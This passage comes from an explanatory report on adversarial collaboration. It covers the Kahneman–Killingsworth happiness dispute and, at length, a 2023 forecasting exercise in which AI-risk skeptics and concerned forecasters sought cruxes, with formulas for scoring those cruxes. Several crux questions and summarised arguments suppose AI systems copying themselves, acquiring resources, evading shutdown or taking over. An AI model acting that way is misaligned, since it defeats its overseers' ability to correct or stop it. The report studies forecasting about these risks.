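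They started by agreeing that both findings were valid and that Killingsworth had the better measure of happiness. That meant Kahneman's plateau should be hidden somewhere in Killingsworth's data. They guessed correctly that it applied only to unhappy people. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that. Among people of middling happiness it rose steadily, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

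Both original studies contained a mistake. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions to which most well-off people gave the happiest possible answers, so their scale identified unhappy people but couldn't distinguish the happy from the very happy. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the plateau. Killingsworth and Kahneman agreed on the new result, and each corrected a claim he had published.

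Deaton took no part, and Killingsworth and colleagues say they were lucky to get such a clean answer. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the joint article treats a correlation as if money caused the happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues include a disclaimer that they only describe associations, but they also write that the suffering of unhappy people "diminishes as income increases". Two former opponents can share an error, much as the AI models in the double crux experiment often settled on the same wrong answer.

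This dispute was also unusually easy to resolve, because each man was right about a different group of people. Someone who thinks AI has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity and someone who thinks the chance is 25% can't both be right unless they are talking about different events.

The other, more recent case concerns people's tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd. Two camps disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the group is also a minority in the viewer's own community. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), used language models to extract each camp's claims, find the main points of disagreement, and suggest experiments. The researchers improved the designs and ran two experiments in which they varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the makeup of the participants'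 communities. The overestimate was larger when the faces belonged to a local minority.

The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The researchers recorded that confidence numerically, which gives better evidence of changed minds than a friendly closing paragraph. The convergence doesn't show that the AI helped, because there was no comparison with a collaboration without AI.

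### How seldom people change their minds

Kahneman would have expected fewer than two successes in five. In his lecture he said that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and that even a successful adversarial collaboration will usually change few minds. He had warned the leaders of the consciousness project about this, and predicted that the theorists would break their promise to take unwelcome results seriously.

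The five cases are not a fair sample, and probably make the method look better than it is. Scientists who agree to work with an opponent are unusual. When Kahneman first proposed a collaboration to two friends who had attacked a paper of his, they turned him down, and one said that a controversy would be more interesting. In both cases where people changed their minds, the dispute was also about a fairly narrow finding, and nobody had to abandon a theory they had spent a career defending.

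Kahneman's evidence came mainly from the handful of projects he took part in, but he had a good explanation for what he saw. People normally reason forward from their theory to what it implies. At first, a person's theory seems to rule out the result that an opponent predicts for a hard test, and agreeing that the test is fair is easier than looking for a way the theory could allow that result. Once the unwelcome result arrives, the person can work backward from it to find a small change to the theory that would allow it, which is much easier than reasoning forward. They then sincerely believe that the experiment proved nothing and that their mistake was accepting the test.

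If this is right, people who name a crux are sincere when they say a particular answer would change their minds, but they are badly placed to keep that promise. Double crux requires them to imagine the answer beforehand, and they may react differently when they have it.

Kahneman also noticed that he could give up the evidence for a view and still keep the view. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of "priming", such as one in which people walked more slowly after thinking about old age. Other researchers largely discredited these studies, and Kahneman publicly retracted the chapter. But he couldn't think of any important opinion he had changed as a result.

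Ordinary people can be more flexible than this. In the second study by Bowes and colleagues, between 54% and 67% of participants rated a political statement as more accurate after reading only a short mock blog post with evidence for it. They had no reputation at stake and had never argued in public for either answer. Those two factors may matter more than intelligence or training, and in both, people who argue professionally about AI are closer to Dehaene than to these participants.

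The clearest concession at the consciousness event was over an old bet. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports integrated information theory, had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that science would identify the brain activity behind consciousness within 25 years. Koch admitted on stage that it hadn't. A bet with a deadline is harder to explain away than a failed prediction, but Koch only had to admit that the answer was late, and could go on believing in the theory.

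Kahneman thought adversarial collaboration was worth doing anyway, because it can change onlookers' minds. The priming researchers never conceded, for example, but he said everyone now knows a graduate student would be unwise to stake a career on the subject. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, said much the same about the consciousness study, telling The New York Times that the best hope was "that other people may change their minds".

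### When the decisive result is decades away

Psychologists can often get their answer quickly. Bowes and colleagues collected the data for each of their studies in about two months, and Killingsworth and Kahneman didn't need any new data. Other tests are slower. The consciousness project took seven years from the first meeting to publication, including a pandemic, according to the team's own history (ARC-COGITATE, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). But all of these researchers could expect to see the result.

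People who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100 can't test that directly. At most, they can agree on early signs, and they also have to agree on what those signs would mean. Suppose they check whether AI passes some worrying test by 2030. The concerned person starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe, and thinks AI is 90% likely to pass if the world is headed for catastrophe and 30% likely to pass if it isn't. A pass would raise that estimate to 50%, and a fail would lower it to about 5%. The skeptic starts at 0.1% and thinks AI is equally likely to pass in either case, so neither result would change the skeptic's estimate.

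These two could sign a protocol, appoint an arbiter, and agree completely in 2030 about whether AI had passed the test, but the result wouldn't put the skeptic's view at risk. They disagree partly about whether the test has anything to do with catastrophe, and running it can't settle that. Hertwig's theory, by contrast, implied particular answers to the Linda question, so students' answers could contradict it the following month.

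Laboratory scientists can also test each other's explanations for disappointing results. Hertwig blamed the extra question, so he removed it, and Kahneman then added more. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further round of tests of the two theories of consciousness, now under way in monkeys and mice. But when an early sign about AI disappoints one side, the next one may be years away, and by then AI may have changed so much that the original sign no longer seems relevant.

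Some parts of the dispute about AI can be tested now. Carol and Dave's experiment with planted faults could produce results within months. They would then have to argue about whether those results will hold for much more capable systems, but they would at least have one result in common.

Kahneman's work with Gary Klein may be the closest parallel, because they relied on discussion rather than a new experiment. Klein admired the intuition of experts such as firefighters, while Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong. After six or seven years they agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, and they became close friends. Yet their attitudes to intuition didn't change, and they still found different things funny. Klein enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic rules lead to stupid mistakes, and Kahneman enjoyed stories in which smug experts fail. Kahneman came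 to think that many scientific disagreements rest on such tastes, and he traced his own to his early twenties. People who disagree about AI could likewise agree on many specific claims and still differ in how worried they are.

Forecasters do have the advantage of being able to say exactly how far they expect their views to move, as Bob did about the economic boom. A scientist who only promises to take a result seriously can later decide that this means changing very little. Some consciousness researchers are now making their commitments more exact. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a project in which the leaders of rival theories register their predictions, and a statistical comparison then measures how well each theory fits the data. The participants in the 2023 exercise on AI also gave numbers for what they expected to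 believe, years before anyone could check the answers.

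## How was the 2023 exercise run, and did the two sides converge?

The 2023 exercise followed up on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on particular threats, and the two groups argued without changing each other's views much. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), described teams that would write explanations good enough to change other people's views. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

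The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a difference of about a factor of eight in odds. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups disagreed much less about other threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

The two groups' failure to converge was odd, because they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. Both underestimated its progress, the superforecasters especially, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports that participants exchanged millions of words, and says the most puzzling scientific question is why rational people with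 an incentive to persuade each other didn't converge.

### What the critics thought had gone wrong

The results didn't puzzle every reader. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before. They then had a couple of months to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions, which Alexander thought was too little time for even a smart person to absorb them.

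Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, had a similar complaint. He felt that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had mostly forgotten there were "smart people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype", so he wasn't ready to argue with them. Another participant, Damien Laird, recalled that comments and chat messages declined as the tournament went on.

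McCluskey may have been unlucky with his teammates. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading labs, but they also included graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks. Other readers blamed the experts because they suspected them of spending too much time with people who shared their worldview and too little with thoughtful skeptics.

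All of these explanations imply that a better discussion would bring the two sides together. If people who know the case for AI risk well discussed only that subject with careful skeptics for two months, and someone kept the conversation going, the forecasts should move. The Institute designed the 2023 exercise partly to test this.

### Choosing the participants

The Institute chose eleven skeptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1%. It picked people who had impressed its staff or other participants with good explanations and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

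For the concerned group, the Institute wanted people who would probably give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, for names. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject, including people at the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the people it chose had strong public records on short-term forecasts. In the published report, everyone has an alias, from Ash to Kim for the skeptics and from Pascal to Zoe for the concerned, so nobody had to change their mind publicly.

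These rules produced a far wider gap than the tournament had found. The median AI expert in 2022 gave 3%, too low for the concerned group, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, low enough for the skeptical group. The two 2023 groups started with odds that differed by a factor of 333, compared with a factor of eight between the median expert and the median superforecaster in 2022. The questions differed slightly, since the 2022 figures cover only extinction. The 2023 results therefore come from 22 people near the ends of the range, and two people with more typical views might find it easier to agree.

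The two groups' starting estimates still nearly overlapped. The most worried skeptic was at 3%, and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 4%, well below the 10% the Institute had expected.

### Eight weeks of discussion

The main work ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The Institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. Some worked longer without pay. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and individual totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours.

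Before the discussion began, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky about how AI could transform the world, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended on AI risk. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe any matching skeptical reading for the concerned group. The exercise was therefore a good test of whether skeptics would become more worried after hearing the case from people who knew it well, but a weaker test of whether the concerned group would become less worried after hearing the best case against.

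Most of the discussion took place in writing, on a forum and forecasting platform built for the project. Moderators picked out areas of disagreement, started threads on them, and stepped in the few times people became combative. Participants also had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. They were supposed to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes together, which is close to the method CFAR teaches.

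The Institute's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few more took place without a moderator. Each side had eleven people, so each person had only about three moderated calls, and fewer than a third of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant can have had one. Tyre's standard is at least four hours for one real disagreement, and by that standard, 80 hours of work on the project included rather little double crux.

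Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff turned around eleven of the most promising into short forecasting questions, for a total of 33. Participants were to spend about ten minutes on each. The staff then reworded four of the best ideas more carefully, and participants spent about an hour on each of those. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if the event happened. The staff used these two numbers and each person's overall forecast of catastrophe to calculate what that person's forecast should be if the event didn't happen.

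The exercise was an adversarial collaboration without the usual experiment, so during the eight weeks the participants had only arguments and the news to respond to. The moderators did some of an arbiter's work. The participants had some influence on the write-up, because the staff showed them results and took suggestions about how to interpret their disagreements.

### How far the medians moved

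By the end, the median skeptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Whether that is much convergence depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds.

| | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
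| Ratio of the two groups' odds | 333 | 208 | |
| Number of doublings in that ratio | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8% |

The last row gives the gap in log odds, a scale on which each doubling of the odds is one equal step. At the start, the skeptic would have had to double their odds more than eight times to match the concerned person's, and at the end almost eight times. So the gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log odds. The concerned group accounted for practically all of the narrowing in percentage points, but the skeptics accounted for about two-fifths of it in log odds.

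Rosenberg and colleagues call this "mild convergence". They seem to have become a little more pessimistic about the method since. The subtitle of their 2024 report referred to its "potential and pitfalls", while Tetlock's CV (2025) lists their 2025 article in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

Even "mild convergence" may overstate the change, because each group had eleven people, so its median was the sixth-ranked forecast. In the concerned group, the same person ranked sixth at the start, with 25%, and at the end, with 20%. If that person hadn't moved, the median would have stayed at 25%, even though five others lowered their forecasts. The skeptics' median also depended on one person, who went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

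The skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, slightly away from the other side, because the two most worried skeptics became less worried. Their median moved slightly toward the other side, so it's hard to say that the group changed its mind. The Institute has published the anonymized forecasts and its code in a repository called *adversarial collab*, so anyone can check the results.

### Why the concerned participants lowered their forecasts

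Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The other five ended where they had begun, at 35%, 30%, 30%, 10% and 9%.

| Start | End | Reason the participant gave |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without humanity soon dying out |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness made it more likely that the world would coordinate or slow AI research |
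| 25% | 20% | People who mattered were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Evidence that early humans did less than expected to wipe out related species |
| 21% | 18% | The original forecast had left out regulation |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Three of the six credited the response to AI among politicians and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and newspapers were beginning to treat AI as a possible danger. The participant who went from 60% to 30% cited a change in what people could respectably say about AI, and a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. The three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points that the concerned group gave up in total, with 30 coming from this participant. The person whose forecast determined the group's median was also among the three.

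The effects of the news and the discussion are hard to separate, though. The participant who went from 21% to 18% reported "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation". The skeptics had argued throughout that people would respond to the danger, and the exercise included several questions about policy, so a skeptic's argument may have prompted this participant to give more weight to the news.

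The participant who started at 65% did credit the forum discussions and the short forecasting questions. But this person now gave a 10% chance that AI would take over and humanity would survive, at least for a while. The ten points had mostly moved from one kind of disaster to another, so the participant was not much less worried about AI.

These updates pose a problem for anyone who relies on people to name their own cruxes. The concerned participants often said that particular policies, such as required testing before release, would make little difference to their forecasts. Yet when politicians merely began to pay attention, several of them lowered their forecasts, one by half. Rosenberg and colleagues think this looks inconsistent. A charitable reading is that participants learned more from a general change of mood than they would have from any single law. Even so, their answers about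 policy would not have led anyone to expect what moved them most that spring.

### What moved the skeptics

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one made no change. The eleventh raised theirs only to correct a typing error. They had entered one in a billion, the bottom of the initial range, instead of one in a million.

The largest increase in percentage points, from 0.4% to 1.1%, came from a skeptic who had begun to worry about a period of transition. During it, AI systems would take more and more control from people without yet being obviously superior, and might come into conflict with them, as a rising power sometimes does with an established one. This skeptic had also come to think it more likely that an AI would have no connection with human beings at all. Both are worries of the concerned group, and this is probably the exercise's best example of a skeptic coming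 to share them.

Another skeptic raised their forecast from one in a hundred million to one in a million. On a call, they had estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized that a forecast should already reflect the changes its owner expects, so they multiplied theirs by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic". This was the largest deliberate change anyone made in proportion to their starting forecast, but it amounted to only about 0.0001 percentage points and didn't affect the skeptics' median.

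Several skeptics changed their forecasts because of wording or arithmetic. One raised their forecast partly because they noticed that a disaster before 2100 would count even if the last people died a century later, and partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton were worried. The same skeptic then worked out that the collapse in world output in the definition implied the death of about 85% of humanity, and partly reversed the increase, ending at 0.2%, up from an initial 0.1%. Another answered a series of questions that break the case for catastrophe into steps, and got a result about a hundred times lower than their forecast. They only halved the forecast, from 0.2% to 0.1%, and explained that they had been hedging upward because the date was so far away and because they disliked forecasting zero.

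Conversation also had effects that didn't last. The most worried skeptic raised their estimate of one part of the risk after discussing instrumental convergence and learning that someone else was more worried than the skeptic had thought. They kept thinking after the exercise formally ended and finished at 2%, down from 3% at the start, partly because they expected regulation to hold back open-source AI. Another skeptic cut their forecast without explanation, then doubled it after seeing that most people's were higher, but still finished at a fifth of their starting forecast.

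Some of these participants clearly listened to the other side, but what they heard raised some forecasts and lowered others, and many of the changes look small compared with the uncertainty participants described. One concerned participant called their forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". If someone could easily have given a forecast of 15% or 30% on another day, a move from 25% to 20% is weak evidence of persuasion.

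### Could each side explain the other's view?

Alexander attributed the 2022 result to people not having absorbed the arguments. To check this, the Institute surveyed the participants at the end of the exercise, asking for each side's three best arguments. Staff then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's version of them.

The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories deserve limited weight without real examples. They also thought people would probably manage to control AI, that there was little reason to be confident AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 was too soon. The concerned participants' version of this case covered the many steps required, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of real examples, and people's ability to keep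 control.

The skeptics, in turn, reproduced all of the concerned group's arguments. The concerned group had argued that AI was progressing fast, that nobody knew how to make it pursue the right goals, and that competition would make companies careless. They also thought AI systems with many different goals would seek resources and resist shutdown, and that past events were a poor guide to something so new. One skeptic, Blake, wrote as if he belonged to the concerned group, beginning a point with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", where "their" referred to his own side.

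Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups understood each other well enough that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. That seems broadly right, but the main points in the concerned participants' version of the skeptics' case omit the skeptics' doubts about whether AI would want to harm people and their belief that 2100 is too soon. A few individuals came close to these points. Both omissions matter because the report counts disagreements about how soon AI will far surpass people, and about how often it will develop dangerous goals, among the main sources of the dispute.

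The skeptics were much more likely than the concerned participants to say that one of the best arguments for worrying was that society should be cautious about terrible outcomes even when they are unlikely. That is a good argument for someone who thinks the chance is 0.1%, but someone who thinks it is 25% hardly needs it. The skeptics may have picked the argument for concern that they found most persuasive, which isn't quite the same as seeing the question as the other side did.

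People can also summarize an argument fairly without understanding why anyone would believe it. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. Researchers could test for it by asking each side to predict the other's answers to questions they hadn't discussed, or by mixing the real arguments with the imitations and seeing whether readers could tell them apart. In the survey, the staff who had run the exercise judged how similar the two were.

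The survey didn't ask people whether they felt understood, but some volunteered that the other side had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. It did ask how satisfied they were with the other group. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. That is a decent result after two months of arguing about AI risk, but at least a few people may have felt they hadn't had a proper hearing.

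### How well the exercise tested the critics' explanation

The report calls the evidence against the critics "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion, and "moderate" is the better word. The exercise gave participants far more time on AI than the 2022 tournament did, included people who knew the case for concern well, and checked that each side could repeat the other's arguments. The forecasts still hardly moved. If the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts were low mainly because they didn't know the arguments, at least a few of the nine in this group should have ended up much more worried, but none of the skeptics finished with a forecast above 2%.

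The Institute had chosen skeptics who would be hard to persuade. They had already spent four months in a tournament whose organizers rewarded persuasion, and had still given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. Anyone the tournament had made more worried than that wasn't eligible. For the concerned side, the Institute wanted people who could present their case clearly, which favors those who have made it many times. The psychologists' experience suggests that people who have argued for a position in public are slow to abandon it. Choosing people for a cooperative manner may have offset some of this, though nobody knows how much.

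The exercise was also a weaker test of the complaint that worried experts hadn't met good skeptics. The concerned participants met nine superforecasters, but at most two of the skeptics were experts on AI. Some skeptics said that technical questions were outside their field. A concerned researcher could reasonably give more weight to a skeptical machine learning scientist than to a generalist who says that forecasting is hard. The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours on the exercise, including reading, calls and dozens of forecasts, so some of them can't have spent very long on the other side's arguments.

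Open Philanthropy's role is another reason for caution. It paid for the project, supplied the first names for the concerned group, recommended reading for the skeptics and provided one of the outside speakers. There is no sign that it tried to influence the result, and the skeptics did not become much more worried. But the concerned group came largely from one network, made up of the foundation's contacts and the wider effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. People who became similarly concerned by another route might have argued differently or conceded different points.

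The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group, which isn't on the report's list of limitations. The Institute could have asked 22 similar people for their forecasts in April 2023 and again at the end of May, without holding any discussions in between. They would have read the same news about GPT-4. If the worried ones had also dropped from 25% to 20%, the discussions would not explain the convergence. If their forecasts had risen as they saw what GPT-4 could do, the discussions might have lowered participants' forecasts by more than the published numbers show. A third group could have talked for eight weeks without looking for cruxes, to show whether looking for them added anything to ordinary conversation. Without these groups, the exercise shows that most of the disagreement remained after two months, but not how much the method reduced it.

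## How can the strength of a crux be measured?

During the eight weeks, participants also forecast how they would respond to evidence that didn't exist yet. Rosenberg and colleagues used these conditional forecasts to compare very different questions. One question might be about a likely event that would barely change anyone's forecast, and another about an unlikely one that would change it completely.

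Each question was scored in two ways. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. Let U mean that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C mean that the answer to the crux question is "yes". P(U) is a person's current forecast of U, and P(U|C) is the forecast they would make if they learned that C is true.

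### What one person expects to learn

Both measures start from a rule that scores forecasters by the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who gave it 80% scores −0.10 and someone who gave it 20% scores −0.70, so scores nearer zero are better. Using base 10 reproduces the figures of Rosenberg and colleagues.

Suppose the right probability of an event is q, but a forecaster says p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is how much better the forecaster would score, on average, by saying q instead. For a yes-or-no event, the formula is:

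D(q‖p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. To find the value of information, take p as the person's present forecast and q as the forecast they would make after learning the answer. Then weight the two possible answers by how likely the person thinks they are:

Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

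Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. This person thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. They would raise their forecast to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't.

| Answer | Probability | Divergence from 20% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (forecast becomes 28%) | 0.35 | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
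| No (forecast becomes 15.7%) | 0.65 | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |
| Value of information | | | 0.0045 |

The number 0.0045 means little without comparing it to the value of the best possible question, which is U itself. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would move this person to 100% with probability 0.2 and to 0% with probability 0.8. The value of that information is 0.2 × log 5 + 0.8 × log 1.25, or 0.217. The crux is worth 2.08% of this, a figure that Rosenberg and colleagues call its percent of maximum. The concerned group's better cruxes have about the same percentage.

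The maximum depends on how sure a person already is. It is 0.24 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already almost certain. Comparisons between the groups therefore depend heavily on whether they use the raw score or the percentage of the maximum. The concerned group's best question for 2030 was 40 times as informative as the skeptics' by median raw score, but only about twice as informative as a percentage of the maximum.

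A question can score well without settling much. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and a question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". If "yes" would raise their forecast to 3.4% and "no" would lower it to 0.4%, the question scores nearly 10% of the maximum. Other questions on alarming subjects score zero. One example in the Forecasting Research Institute's published data is Eve, a skeptic whose forecast was 3% when she answered a question about cyberattacks. The question was whether AI would be behind most of the costliest attacks and an attack would also kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve thought this 15% likely, but her forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3% either way.

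A crux's value of information can stay the same even when people reverse their view of what the evidence would mean, because the score doesn't depend on whether the evidence would raise or lower their forecasts. Participants answered the question about two AI disasters by 2030 twice, first quickly and later at length. Among concerned participants, the median forecast after such disasters was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the slower one, where individual answers were as far apart as 6% and 90%. The group's median value of information was almost identical in the two versions, at 0.00048 and 0.00049.

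### How much closer two people should get

Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement between two people by adding two divergences. One is what the first person would gain by adopting the second's forecast, if the second is right. The other is the same quantity with the two people swapped.

The sum equals the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds, so it combines the two measures of disagreement that gave such different results for 2023. On this scale, the gap between the two groups' medians fell by 27% during the exercise, from 0.63 to 0.46. The gap shrank by a smaller proportion in percentage points or log odds alone, because the combined measure includes both falls.

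The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the disagreement expected once both people learn the answer. If it's positive, the question is a convergent crux, and if it's negative, a divergent one. The two people usually disagree about how likely each answer is, so the calculation needs a single probability for C. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product of the two people's odds.

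The researchers work through the calculation for Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group. The crux is whether evaluators will find by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation (the dangerous-capabilities question). The researchers ranked all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant by how much of their disagreement its answer should remove, and Blake and Yael came in the middle.

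| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Present forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% |
| Forecast after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Forecast after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 to 1, and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.285 to 1, or a probability of 22.17%. The remaining steps are to calculate how far apart the pair are now and how far apart they would be after each answer, then to average the two later distances, with 22.17% of the weight on "yes".

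| Measure of the gap | Now | After "yes" | After "no" | Expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of divergences | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 5.35% |
| Percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 4.6% |
| Doublings of the odds | 7.21 | 7.64 | 6.93 | 7.09 | 1.7% |

Rosenberg and colleagues use the top row. The expected disagreement is 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or 0.466, which is 5.35% below 0.493. They also describe the result as a fall of about 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.48. That fall is 5.35% of 22.7, but a percentage calculated on one scale doesn't carry over to another. Weighting the gaps directly gives 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or 21.7, a fall of about 1.0 point.

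The correction is small, and the crux looks weak on all three scales. For comparison, the growth question that divided the imaginary Alice and Bob would remove 99.3% of their disagreement on the first scale. If the answer were "yes", Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more so. All the expected convergence comes from the more likely answer, "no", which would make Yael somewhat less worried.

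### Limits on what anyone can expect

A forecast should already allow for what its owner might learn, as one skeptic realized during the exercise. In symbols:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

The average of a person's possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal their present forecast. The person at 20% has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3. Multiplied by its probability, each change comes to 2.8 points, so the two cancel out.

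This puts a strict limit on how much a skeptic can expect to change. Suppose someone at 0.1% thinks there is a 10% chance that their forecast will one day reach 1% or more. Those cases contribute at least 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, to their present forecast. That is all of it, so the forecast would have to fall to zero in the other 90% of cases. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that any chance above 10% would be inconsistent. The limit holds over any length of time, because the same reasoning applies to the first moment the forecast reaches 1%.

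By the same arithmetic, the person at 0.1% can put at most a 0.4% chance on ever reaching 25%. To think that shift likely, they would already have to be more worried. But someone at 25% can consistently put a 75% chance on ending up at 0.1%, as long as they expect to be close to certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases.

Participants' forecasts usually satisfied the equation. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the kind of mistake they checked for with the example of a woman who has a 10% chance of getting out of a meeting by 5:30 and, if she does, a 50% chance of leaving work on time. Her overall chance of leaving on time must be at least 5%, so a forecast of 1% would be inconsistent. Six of the 647 sets of forecasts still had this problem after the staff asked for corrections. The staff dropped those six, along with seven that implied catastrophe was impossible or certain if the crux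 didn't come true.

Calculating P(U|not C) from the other forecasts saved time, but it makes the result sensitive to rounding when the forecasts are tiny. For example, a skeptic might put P(U) at 0.1% and the chance of a crux resolving "yes" at 5%. If their forecast for U after a "yes" is 1%, their calculated forecast after a "no" is 0.053%. If their forecast after a "yes" is 2%, the calculated forecast is zero.

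A second limit is that if two people give a crux the same probability, learning the answer won't, on average, bring their forecasts closer together. Suppose they put the risk at 5% and 25%, and both give the crux a 50% chance. After a "yes" they would be at 10% and 40%, and after a "no" at 0% and 10%. The gap is 20 points now and would become either 30 or 10, which averages 20. The average gap equals the present one because each person's average future forecast equals their present forecast. The only exception is when some answer would make the less worried person the more worried one, and then the average gap is bigger.

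People who agree on how likely a crux is therefore can't expect the answer to bring them closer in percentage points. Nor can they expect it to reduce the sum of divergences, because the average divergence between two sets of forecasts can't be less than the divergence between their averages. Only the gap in log odds can shrink on average when both people give C the same probability. On the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues chose, an event can be a convergent crux only if people disagree about how likely it is, as Alice and Bob did. If both sides think an event is 20% likely and disagree only about what it would mean, the question won't score as a convergent crux, though it may be well worth studying.

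### Whose probability should count?

Because of the second limit, the result depends heavily on which single probability is used for C, as the example of Blake and Yael shows. If Blake's 15% is used for both of them, the expected gap falls by 1.8 points and the sum of divergences falls by 9.6%, which makes the question a strong convergent crux. If Yael's 31.5% is used, the expected gap doesn't change and the sum of divergences rises by 0.2%, which makes the question very slightly divergent. The published figure of 5.35% depends on a probability that neither of them holds.

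It isn't even clear that the evaluators' findings would produce the convergence. If Yael met Blake partway today on what AI will be able to do by 2030, by accepting the compromise figure of 22.17%, Yael's forecast of catastrophe would have to fall from 22.9% to 21.9%. That 1.0-point drop equals the entire expected convergence, and it would happen before anyone had learned the answer.

There is a reasonable case for using the geometric mean of odds. Nobody knows the right probability, so any summary for a pair has to combine their two probabilities somehow, and this method treats them equally. It also gives probabilities for "yes" and "no" that add up to 100%, unlike the geometric mean of the plain probabilities, which for Blake and Yael gives 21.7% for "yes" and 76.3% for "no", a total of 98%.

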